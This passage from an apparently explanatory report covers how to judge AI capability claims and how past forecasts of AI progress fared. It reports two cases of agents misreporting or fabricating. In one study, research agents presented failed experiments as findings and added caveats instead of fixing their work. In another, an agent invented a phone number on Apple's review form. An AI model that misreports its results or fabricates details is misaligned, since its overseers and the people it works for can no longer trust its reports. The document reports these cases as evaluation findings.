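Public code shows a similar gap. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates, using a program trained to recognise AI-written code, that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. If all of that code had been additional, output would have risen by 41%, but the estimated increase is 3.6%. AI therefore seems mostly to have replaced code that people would have written anyway. They may have spent the time saved on other work, and there are signs that programmers who use AI move into new areas more readily. Counting code contributions would miss much of that benefit.

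### Can agents do the research as well as the engineering?

If AI could take over whole research projects, fewer human bottlenecks would remain. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether it can, using questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for the model and a separate computing budget to find an answer and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers, acting as conference reviewers.

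The agents reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers fixed a bug in the harness, but the agents solved every other engineering problem themselves. Both papers still received clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and then presented the failures as findings. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Each agent left more than half of its model budget unspent.

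The graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But the agents' own reviews raised many of the same objections and never recommended acceptance. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's harness failed in much the same ways.

Twelve collaborators predicted the results before the experiment. Their median probability that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30%, and ten of them correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, which didn't happen. They underestimated the agents' engineering ability, unlike the experts in METR's first trial, who had overestimated how much AI would help.

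It is unclear how much the failures would slow AI development. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies depends on open-ended research. Much of that work may instead consist of improving a measurable result, which agents do much better. Two research questions are also too few to estimate a success rate, and more capable models have come out since.

### Judging a model from a few answers

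Most users form an opinion of a new model by trying it. If it answers a hard question correctly, they assume that it can answer easier ones, as they would with a person. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, show how this habit can make a better model less useful. A model's performance in use depends on which questions people give it:

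performance in use = Σ h(x) × t(x)

Here h(x) is the share of use that goes to question x, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its users know this and ask it nothing else, so all its answers are correct. A second model can also do multivariable calculus but fails at ordinary calculus. If its users conclude that it is good at all mathematics and divide their questions equally among the three subjects, a third of its answers are wrong.

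Vafa and colleagues showed people how a model had answered one question, then asked whether this changed their expectations for another. They collected 18,972 such judgements and trained a small language model to predict them. According to its predictions, a wrong answer changes people's expectations 46% of the time and a right answer 32% of the time. An evaluator may therefore underrate a model after seeing one embarrassing mistake, or trust it too widely after seeing an impressive answer.

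They then scored eight models on how well these predicted expectations matched the models' real answers. GPT-4 scored best (0.569) when users needed only 50% confidence to rely on a model, but worst (0.379) when they needed 99%. All eight scores at 99% were between 0.379 and 0.392, so the ranking is weak evidence against GPT-4. The study also simulated people's expectations after a single answer, and users have since had more than two years to learn where models fail.

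### Open-world evaluations and their cost

A more thorough way to test a model is to give it a long, realistic job and examine everything it does. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) calls this an open-world evaluation. Such an evaluation typically covers one or a few tasks that would take a person days or weeks, often with real customers or websites. Evaluators may step in when an obstacle is unrelated to the ability they are testing, such as a check that blocks automated visitors. On a benchmark, the same obstacle would count as a failure and make the model look weaker than it is.

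In their first such evaluation, Kapoor and colleagues told an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, with one avoidable intervention when it forgot where it had stored some login details. It also invented a phone number for Apple's review form. This was visible in the logs, but a score based only on whether the app appeared in the store would not have reflected it.

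The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 paid for developing the app. The rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review, so a better-designed run could be much cheaper. High costs are difficult to avoid on harder tasks. For example, Anthropic spent about $20,000 on an experiment in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run.

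At these prices, evaluators can rarely afford enough runs to measure reliability. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate from 2.5% to 100%. Ten successes in ten attempts would raise the lower limit to 69%, but the ten attempts would cost about $10,000 for the app or $200,000 for the compiler. Comparing a new model with its predecessor would double the cost.

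## Checking the judgement against the record of forecasts

Checking an evaluator's forecasts is a much cheaper way to test their judgement than running a $20,000 experiment. Predicting how well models will do in a year requires a view of how good they are now and how fast they are improving. Evaluators will usually predict scores that are too low if they dismiss half of every reported gain as hype, and too high if they believe every announcement. A forecast is also harder to reinterpret afterwards than a verdict such as "a modest improvement".

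A forecasting record tests an evaluator's judgement only indirectly, because errors can cancel. An evaluator who underrates today's models but overrates the speed of progress may still predict next year's score correctly. Forecasting a benchmark score also involves predicting what will be reported, including the effects of contamination, which is different from judging capability.

### Contests from 2019 to 2023

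From 2021 to 2023, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised forecasts of benchmark scores, including scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and that many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), scores on benchmarks such as MATH were at the far upper end of what forecasters had thought possible. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become more accurate, but superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, still underestimated progress.

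Open Philanthropy (2023) reviewed a larger set of forecasts that it had commissioned from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear outcomes. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the 69 forecasts taken together showed no sign of bias. Some of the questions about computing power had little to do with AI progress, since the supercomputers they covered mostly run scientific simulations.

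About 70% of the forecasts scored better than a forecast that treated every result in the allowed range as equally likely. But their average score was 0.70, well below the site's average of 2.17 for numerical questions (the scale is logarithmic, and higher is better). Open Philanthropy found no strong evidence that forecasts made about two years ahead were worse than those made less than a year ahead. It also found no benefit from having more forecasters on a question.

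### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants discussed their forecasts in four stages and had incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. They made their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release.

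By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had outcomes. Four concerned AI benchmarks or competitions, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had put on the actual results:

| Result | Experts (%) | Superforecasters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4 | 9.3 |
| MMLU score | 25.0 | 7.2 |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 43.5 | 20.1 |
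| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6 | 2.3 |
| Average | 24.6 | 9.7 |

If these are probabilities of a result at least as good as the actual one, an unbiased forecaster's figures would be spread evenly between 0 and 100% and average about 50%. For four independent questions, the chance that such figures add up to s or less, where s is at most 1, is

chance = s⁴/24

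The superforecasters' probabilities add up to 0.389, which gives a chance of about 1 in 1,000. The experts' add up to 0.985, which gives about 4%.

But the four results were not independent, because the same advances in language models raised all of them. If they had been perfectly correlated, the chances would be about 10% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. The tournament clearly shows that both groups underestimated AI progress between 2022 and 2025, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so in another period.

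The same people overestimated progress on climate technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain the result. Superforecasters expected that equipment for removing carbon dioxide from the air would capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

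The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. If accuracy is roughly normally distributed, that is like moving from the 50th to the 84th percentile. The median forecast may have slightly outperformed simply assuming no change, but it did not beat extending the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. Both rules had an advantage because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

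Pooling can't remove an error that people share. When nearly everyone expects too little progress, so will their median.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI trends, ran a survey of forecasts for 2025. It received answers from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Five questions asked for the best score that any model would reach on a benchmark by the end of the year. The table uses the results in an analysis by Epoch AI, AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The last column is

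ratio = (median forecast − starting score)/(actual score − starting score)

A ratio below 1 means that the median respondent underestimated the gain.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Actual score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
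| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 |

On RE-Bench, the code that a model starts with scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1. The five ratios average 0.90, which is much better than the record of earlier contests.

Some of the ratios are less exact than they look. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and Epoch AI initially recorded the final score as 66.3%, which would have given a ratio of 0.85. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and untested leading models might have scored higher.

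The largest miss was on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. Epoch AI read the explanations from a few dozen respondents. Some had expected the tasks to be hard and had not extended the existing trend. Many thought developers would be reluctant to publish high scores, because these would suggest their models could carry out cyberattacks. A respondent could therefore have judged the models' ability well and still made a poor forecast.

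The survey had also given respondents an outdated starting point. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) say in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they did not know at the time that a US government institute had measured a score of 45% for OpenAI's o1. Adding the same 27 points to 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and cut the miss from 20 points to 10. Chance could explain much of the remaining miss. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, notes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the final score was 32 out of 39 tasks, so its standard error is about 6 points.

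Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. They argued that developers were training hard for the benchmark and that scores tend to rise quickly towards the maximum once they start climbing. But their median forecast of 88% was above the 83.6% that a model would score by solving every task except those OpenAI later found to be flawed. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks were holding scores near 80%. It put the error rate at 5 to 10% and pointed out that models had between them solved 87% of the tasks. But some of those solutions may have been memorised fixes, so respondents may have overestimated progress by less than they overestimated the score.

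### How one announcement moved the forecasts

OpenAI announced o3, with its disputed FrontierMath score of about 25%, while the survey was still open. Epoch AI says that the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the final result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. These must be percentage points, because Binksmith and colleagues report that o3's score, which they give as 24%, already exceeded the earlier median. The two medians were therefore roughly 11% and 51%.

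The ratio of 0.98 for FrontierMath therefore combines forecasts from two groups, one too low and one too high. People who answered before the announcement expected less than a quarter of the year's gain. Those who answered later expected a rise of about 27 points from o3's 24%, but the actual rise was 17. The leaderboard lists 138 people who answered before the announcement and 275 after it. With a different mix, the overall median could have been well above or below 40%.

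Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result, and the average was 81%. This is good evidence that respondents knew roughly how uncertain they were, but it is weaker than 127 to 149 independent forecasts per question would be. All the ranges for a question are checked against the same result, so one surprise can make many of them miss together.

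### Revenue, dangerous capabilities and public concern

Respondents did worse when they forecast AI's effects outside benchmarks. They expected the combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the respondents' 80% ranges contained that figure.

Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave combined revenue as $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would give about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose to 4.8 times its level at the end of 2024.

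Respondents made the opposite error about public opinion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%, but about 0.6% did.

Four more questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% probability for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, which gives a Brier score of

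((0.60 − 1)² + (0.65 − 1)² + (0.30 − 1)²)/3 ≈ 0.26

This is about the same as answering 50% every time. Almost two-thirds of the error comes from the weapons question, where many respondents had not expected models to give meaningful help to people without expertise. The outcome of that question is also debatable, because OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025, and the following month Binksmith and colleagues thought the change had made the question impossible to settle. For the same reason, nobody scored the fourth question, on persuasion.

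### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies predict. The experts also disagree widely. About half of the variation in their forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty.

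Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

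That set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time. A lucky run is more likely than that to decide the answer, because the question asks for the highest score by any model. A reader of the institute's post adds that earlier models had together already solved three of the problems, though none had solved more than one. The experts clearly underestimated the reported score, but 15 problems are too few to measure precisely how far they underestimated the models.

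The panel's next clear test used METR's time horizon at 80% reliability instead of the usual 50%. The best value was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, METR published a value of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. In less than three weeks, the best value had risen by 84% of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of December.

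Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. If the horizon instead doubled every four months, the rate that Ho and colleagues' capability scale implied for METR's 50% horizon, it would pass 6 hours by the end of the year. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, had predicted 6 hours. Todd (2026) explains in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that early in 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. His own early forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

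The experts also expected progress to slow sharply. Their median date for an 8-hour horizon was 2030, which means the horizon would take three to four years after 2026 to double little more than once. Superforecasters expected faster progress on this question and gave 2028, while the public gave 2037.

### AI 2027, a scenario that ran ahead of events

People who expect very fast progress have made errors in the other direction. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. The group later graded the scenario by comparing the pace of real events with the pace it predicted. An event that arrives on time scores 1, and one that takes twice as long scores 0.5.

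AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace of progress at about 0.65 times the scenario's, so a year of the scenario's progress took about 18 months in reality. The figure depends on how the graders combine the predictions. Averaging 15 individual predictions gives 0.75, but seven of them concern computing power, so the group preferred to average across categories.

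The scenario was furthest off on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, so the predicted gain was about five times the actual one. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI sped up AI research less than predicted, partly because the group had overestimated how large the speedup already was when the scenario began.

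In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimated pace to between 0.7 and 0.9. Part of the increase may have come about because the group stopped counting the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the large miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. The group's largest remaining error was about public concern, which it had also expected to grow faster than it did.

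The authors graded their own work and had discretion over some of the grading choices. They did publish the individual predictions and results for 2025, so others can regrade them. The scenario also described a faster future than some of its authors thought most likely. One of them had a median date of 2030 for an AI that could outperform the best human programmers, while the group's model gave December 2028. The grading therefore shows that the scenario was too fast, but not whether its authors' best estimates were.

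### Early results for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (AI Futures Project, 2026) invited forecasts until 25 January. The questions run to the end of the year, but some individual forecasts can already be compared with events.

Cotra published her forecasts in January. They included five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of December, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. She scored them on 13 August, with help from two AI models, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Among the easier tasks, AI had completed a Pokémon game and solved every problem in the 2026 mathematical olympiad, and it could probably produce a simple visual novel. Among the harder ones, it was still far from being able to organise a wedding. The only harder task it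 might already have been able to do was research good enough for a top mathematics journal. It had found proofs for open problems, but other people doubted that it could write the paper unaided.

Cotra concludes that AI is reaching these milestones 30 to 50% faster than she predicted. The number of milestones reached so far supports this only weakly. Her probabilities imply five successes by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2), or about three by mid-August if they arrive at a steady rate. She found three, or four if the mathematics paper is included. She also warns that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

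Her numerical forecasts are mixed so far. By early March, she already thought her forecast of a 24-hour time horizon at 50% reliability was too low. She also predicted that the best model would reach 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, up from 154. In the September edition of the index, the best score rose by 9.4 points between November 2025 and June 2026, or about 16 points a year, which is close to the rate she had assumed.

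### Who still underestimates progress?

Forecasts have continued to underestimate AI progress since 2023, but the error now depends heavily on who is forecasting. The expert panel and its superforecasters were still too cautious in late 2025 and 2026. Respondents to AI Digest's survey, who had chosen to follow AI closely, were nearly right about benchmarks in 2025, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred.

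Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in October 2026 and concluded that he and almost everyone else, except the leaders of AI companies, had expected too little progress. In August 2025 he forecast that the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 would be 32%, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025. He had forecast 97% for 2030, but reports that the best score was already 94% in September 2026.

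Part of the rise from 40% to 94% may come from changes to the benchmark, if the later score is from the version that Epoch AI corrected in June 2026. Epoch AI's index assumes a 43% error rate for the old version, which would make a score of 40% equal to about 70% on sound problems. The rise would then be about 24 points instead of 54, which is still large. A forecast of 97% for 2030 could not have been right if the old questions had stayed in use and their faults had kept scores below 60%.

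AI's progress in mathematics surprised researchers even more. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 published AI researchers. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Mathematicians have not yet validated the result, and doing so could take years, but AI has since solved many other open problems.

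Expertise alone does not explain the differences between groups. Experts did better than superforecasters on AI questions in the 2022 tournament, yet the two groups gave almost the same forecast for METR's time horizon in 2026. Superforecasters had also revised their views more. When asked again after nine months how important AI would be by 2040, they raised their answers by 0.39 levels on a ten-level scale, while experts raised theirs by 0.20.

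People who expect human-level AI soon don't necessarily forecast benchmarks better. In AI Digest's survey, respondents who expected it by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later (p = 0.39). The 2022 tournament found no link between accuracy on short-term questions and views about long-term risk. An evaluator's accurate predictions of this year's scores are therefore a reason to trust their predictions for next year, but not their forecast about 2040.

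How far ahead people forecast also seems to matter less than one might expect. The experts' LiveCodeBench Pro forecast for the following year proved wrong within weeks, while AI Digest's one-year forecasts were mostly close. However, few groups have answered the same question over several time spans, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of time from differences between forecasters and benchmarks.

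Forecasters' errors vary more clearly with the type of question. Respondents underestimated AI revenue in 2025, and superforecasters repeated the error when they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd may have overcorrected by forecasting $225 billion for the leading companies. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on total employment or economic output so far, and several groups overestimated public concern. "AI progress is faster than people think" is therefore a poor general rule for adjusting forecasts of AI's effects.

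These records cover few people and few independent events. AI Digest recruited respondents through social media and its own newsletter, and about half of them expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they probably don't represent AI researchers, let alone officials or buyers. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) found that respondents who expected high values on one question tended to expect them on most others.

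Five benchmarks in one year give less evidence than five separate years would. If the errors on n questions all have a correlation of r with one another, they reveal as much about a forecaster's average bias as this many independent questions:

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Five questions with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 provide only as much evidence as 5/3 independent questions, or fewer than two. A whole group of forecasters can therefore look too cautious after one unexpected advance, such as the arrival of reasoning models, or well calibrated after one slow year.

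An evaluator can't simply borrow a correction from another group's record. Doubling the expected gain would have improved the expert panel's forecast of METR's time horizon, but it would have raised AI Digest's FrontierMath forecast from 40% to 78%, when the actual result was 40.7%. It would also have raised AI Digest's SWE-bench Verified forecast to 121%, which is impossible.

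## Combining the claim, the trend and several people's estimates

An evaluator can still use the record of past progress by treating the trend as one estimate of a new model's gain and the developer's claim, once corrected, as another. The more reliable estimate should get more weight. If the trend's prediction has a standard deviation of τ and the corrected claim has one of s, then

combined estimate = (trend/τ² + claim/s²)/(1/τ² + 1/s²)

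combined standard deviation = 1/√(1/τ² + 1/s²)

Suppose the trend predicts a gain of 4 index points with a standard deviation of 2, and the corrected claim implies 7 with a standard deviation of 3. The combined estimate is about 4.9, with a standard deviation of 1.7. The claim gets 31% of the weight, so the estimate is 31% of the way from 4 to 7. If the claim's standard deviation were 1, it would get 80% of the weight and the combined estimate would be 6.4.

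The formula assumes that the two errors are roughly normal and independent. They aren't independent if the evaluator calculates the trend from an index that already includes the new model, or if the tester used the trend to arrive at the measurement, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When the trend is out of date

Shrinkage toward an old trend underrates new models when progress speeds up. Epoch AI's index has risen by 15 points a year since April 2024, compared with 8 before. At the new rate, a model released four months after its predecessor would gain 5 points, but an evaluator using the old trend would expect 2.7. With the standard deviations above, the combined estimate would average 3.4 points, about a third too low. The error would recur with every release until the evaluator updated the trend.

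The combined standard deviation doesn't depend on how far apart the two estimates are, so it can't be used to detect a conflict between them. A claim of 20 points would produce a combined estimate of 8.9, still with a standard deviation of 1.7. But the difference between claim and trend should have a standard deviation of only √(2² + 3²), or 3.6 points, and a claim of 20 differs from the trend by 4.4 times that amount. An evaluator who sees such a gap should look for a mistake in the claim or a change in the pace of progress before averaging the two.

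One remedy is to assign a probability to faster progress. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that the normal gain is still 4 points and a 10% chance that it has risen to 8. The 10% is a judgement, but leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero. A claim of 7 points raises the probability of the faster pace only to 13%, and the estimated gain is 5.3 points instead of the 4.9 it would be if the evaluator ignored that possibility. A claim of 14 points raises the probability to 57%, and the estimate is 8.6 instead of 7.1.

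### An invented model, from announcement to estimate

Suppose a developer releases Model B three and a half months after Model A. On a benchmark with 400 questions, Model A scored 60% and Model B scores 74%. An outside tester repeated both runs with the same harness and got the same scores.

1. Stated score. The gain is 14 percentage points. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, its standard error is 2.3 points.
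2. Selection. The developer says that it chose Model B from ten variants whose scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and that it tested only one version of Model A. With a correlation of 0.5 between variants, the noise that affected the choice was about 1.55 points. The formula for the winner's curse gives an overstatement of 1.54 × 1.55²/2.5, or about 1.5 points, which leaves a gain of 12.5. The evaluator allows 1 point for error in this correction.
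3. New questions. On 225 fresh questions, Model B leads by 8.4 points, with a standard error of 3.2. This result needs no correction for selection, because the developer didn't use these questions to choose the model. The evaluator judges that leaks of the old questions could distort the gain by about 2 points either way, which raises the standard deviation of the 12.5 points to 3.2 as well. The two results are now equally reliable, so the evaluator averages them and gets about 10.5 points.
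4. Common scale. The corrected scores are 60% and 70.5%, a difference of 0.466 on the logistic scale. If the benchmark's slope is 1.6 and one unit of capability equals 24 index points, the gain is 24 × 0.466/1.6, or 7.0 index points. Its standard deviation combines 1.7 points of error from the previous step, 1.4 for uncertainty about the slope, and 2 because one benchmark may not reflect general capability.
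5. Shrinkage. At 14 index points a year, the trend predicts about 4 points. With a standard deviation of 2 for the trend, the final estimate is 4.9.

| Step | Gain | Standard deviation | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated score | 14 percentage points | 2.3 | Scores, number of questions | Correlation between models |
| Selection | 12.5 percentage points | 2.5 | Developer's account of its variants | Correlation between variants |
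| New questions | 10.5 percentage points | 2.3 | Fresh test | Likely effect of leaks |
| Common scale | 7.0 index points | 3.0 | Slope fitted to other models' scores | How well one benchmark reflects capability |
| Shrinkage | 4.9 index points | 1.7 | Past rate of progress | Whether that rate still holds |

Taken at face value, the announcement implies a gain of 9.6 index points, or about eight months of progress. The final estimate is about four months, with a 95% range from under 1.5 to 7 months.

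Shrinkage removes 2.1 index points, more than the correction for selection (1.1) or the one for new questions (1.5). Its size depends heavily on the standard deviation chosen for the trend. A value of 2 is plausible, since Claude Opus 5 beat the trend by 1.6 points and GPT-5 fell 1.4 short of it in the September edition of the index. With a value of 4, the estimate would be 5.9. Three more benchmarks that also implied 7 points would raise the estimate to 5.9 too, if their errors were independent. An evaluator who suspects that the trend is too low can therefore collect more evidence about the model instead of arguing about the trend.

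### Five ways to pool probabilities

Other evaluators would make different judgements at these steps. Suppose three of them give probabilities of 10%, 20% and 50% that the next edition of the index will put Model B at least 6 points above Model A. The simplest ways to combine these are the mean and the median. A third is the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are p/(1 − p):

pooled odds = (1/9 × 1/4 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.303, which is a probability of 23%

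A fourth is to push this result away from 50% by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. With an exponent of 1.5, the odds become 0.167 and the probability becomes 14%.

| Pooling rule | Probability (%) | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Median | 20 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 23 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Geometric mean of odds, exponent 1.5 | 14 | 0.73 | 0.02 |

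The forecast of 14% scores worst if the event happens and best if it doesn't. Over many such questions, lowering the forecast from 23% to 14% would improve the average Brier score only if fewer than about 19% of the events happened.

Unlike the other rules, the mean is guaranteed to score at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average. Its Brier score equals the average of the individual Brier scores minus the variance of the forecasts. In the example the variance is 0.029, so the mean's score is 0.029 lower, and so better, than the average individual score, whatever the outcome.

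Making an extreme forecast more extreme doesn't change the median, but it can greatly change the geometric mean of odds. If the most sceptical evaluator says 1% instead of 10%, the median stays at 20%, the mean falls to 24% and the geometric mean falls to 12%. A forecast of 0% would reduce the geometric mean to zero, however high the other forecasts were.

Pushing the average forecast away from 50% makes sense when people have different information. Suppose two evaluators start at 50%, and each finds a separate clue that doubles the odds. Both will say 67%, so their average is also 67%. But someone who knew both clues would double the odds twice and say 80%, which is what applying an exponent of 2 to the average's odds gives. If both evaluators had found the same clue, 67% would be right. Evaluators of a new model have often read the same announcement and looked at the same leaderboards,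 so an exponent that works on other subjects may be too high for AI progress.

The fifth method is to give more weight to people with better records. If the evaluator who said 50% has the best record and gets half the weight, and the other two get a quarter each, the weighted mean is 32.5%. Records based on a few questions are mostly noise, so the weights should stay close to equal until there are many results.

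### Why pooling can't remove a shared bias

Suppose n people each estimate a model's gain, and each person's error is a shared bias b plus a random error with variance σ². Every pair of random errors has a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average random error is

(1/n²) × (nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²) = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

The first term in the brackets comes from the n individual variances and the second from the n(n − 1) covariances between different people. Adding the square of the bias gives

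expected squared error = b² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

Adding people shrinks only the last term. Suppose everyone is 2 index points too cautious on average, σ is 3 points and ρ is 0.5. The typical error (the square root of the formula) is 3.6 points for one person, 3.1 for five people and 2.9 for a very large group. Removing the bias would reduce the typical error for five people to 2.3 points, which is lower than a very large group would achieve with the bias.

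Lowering the correlation also helps more than adding people. If the five reached their estimates by different methods, so that ρ fell to 0.2, the typical error of their combined estimate would be 2.7 points, which is lower than any number of people could achieve at a correlation of 0.5. An evaluator would do better to combine a benchmark specialist, a software buyer and someone who runs uplift studies than to recruit five people who follow the same index. Each person should write down an estimate before seeing the others', because otherwise the first number may influence the rest.

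### Evidence from tournaments and replication markets

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, pooling the forecasts made them more accurate, but they were still far too low on AI benchmarks.

Results from Metaculus support selecting which forecasters to pool. In its FutureEval tournaments, AI bots compete against ten professional forecasters on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 below. Teams of 30 or more bots did worse than the team of ten. The comparison is fair only if the ten were picked by their record on other questions, since otherwise some of their advantage is luck. Still, the gap of nearly 12 points between the team of ten and the team of 274 is large, given that the professionals' lead over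 the best bots was 20 points at its widest.

It is harder to tell how much the pooling formula itself contributes. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, pooled its participants' forecasts, and the results were 30% more accurate than a prediction market run for American intelligence staff. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Oliver lists several possible explanations for the gap, including that the participants were paid and that the market's users may have trusted secret information too much. He asks whether anyone has separated these effects from that of the pooling method. Unless someone has, we can't attribute the 30% to the formula.

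In replication markets, participants trade contracts on whether a published finding will hold up when another team repeats the study, which is close to what an evaluator has to judge. In 2021, Gordon and colleagues combined four such projects in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 103 findings. The markets predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly. Market prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.58 and average answers to a simple survey at 0.56, so trading added little to averaging people's answers. An evaluator could run a similar survey on whether an independent run will confirm at least half of a reported AI gain. But the 73% may not carry over, because AI developers choose their benchmarks and harnesses differently from how psychologists design experiments.

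### What leaderboard betting markets measure

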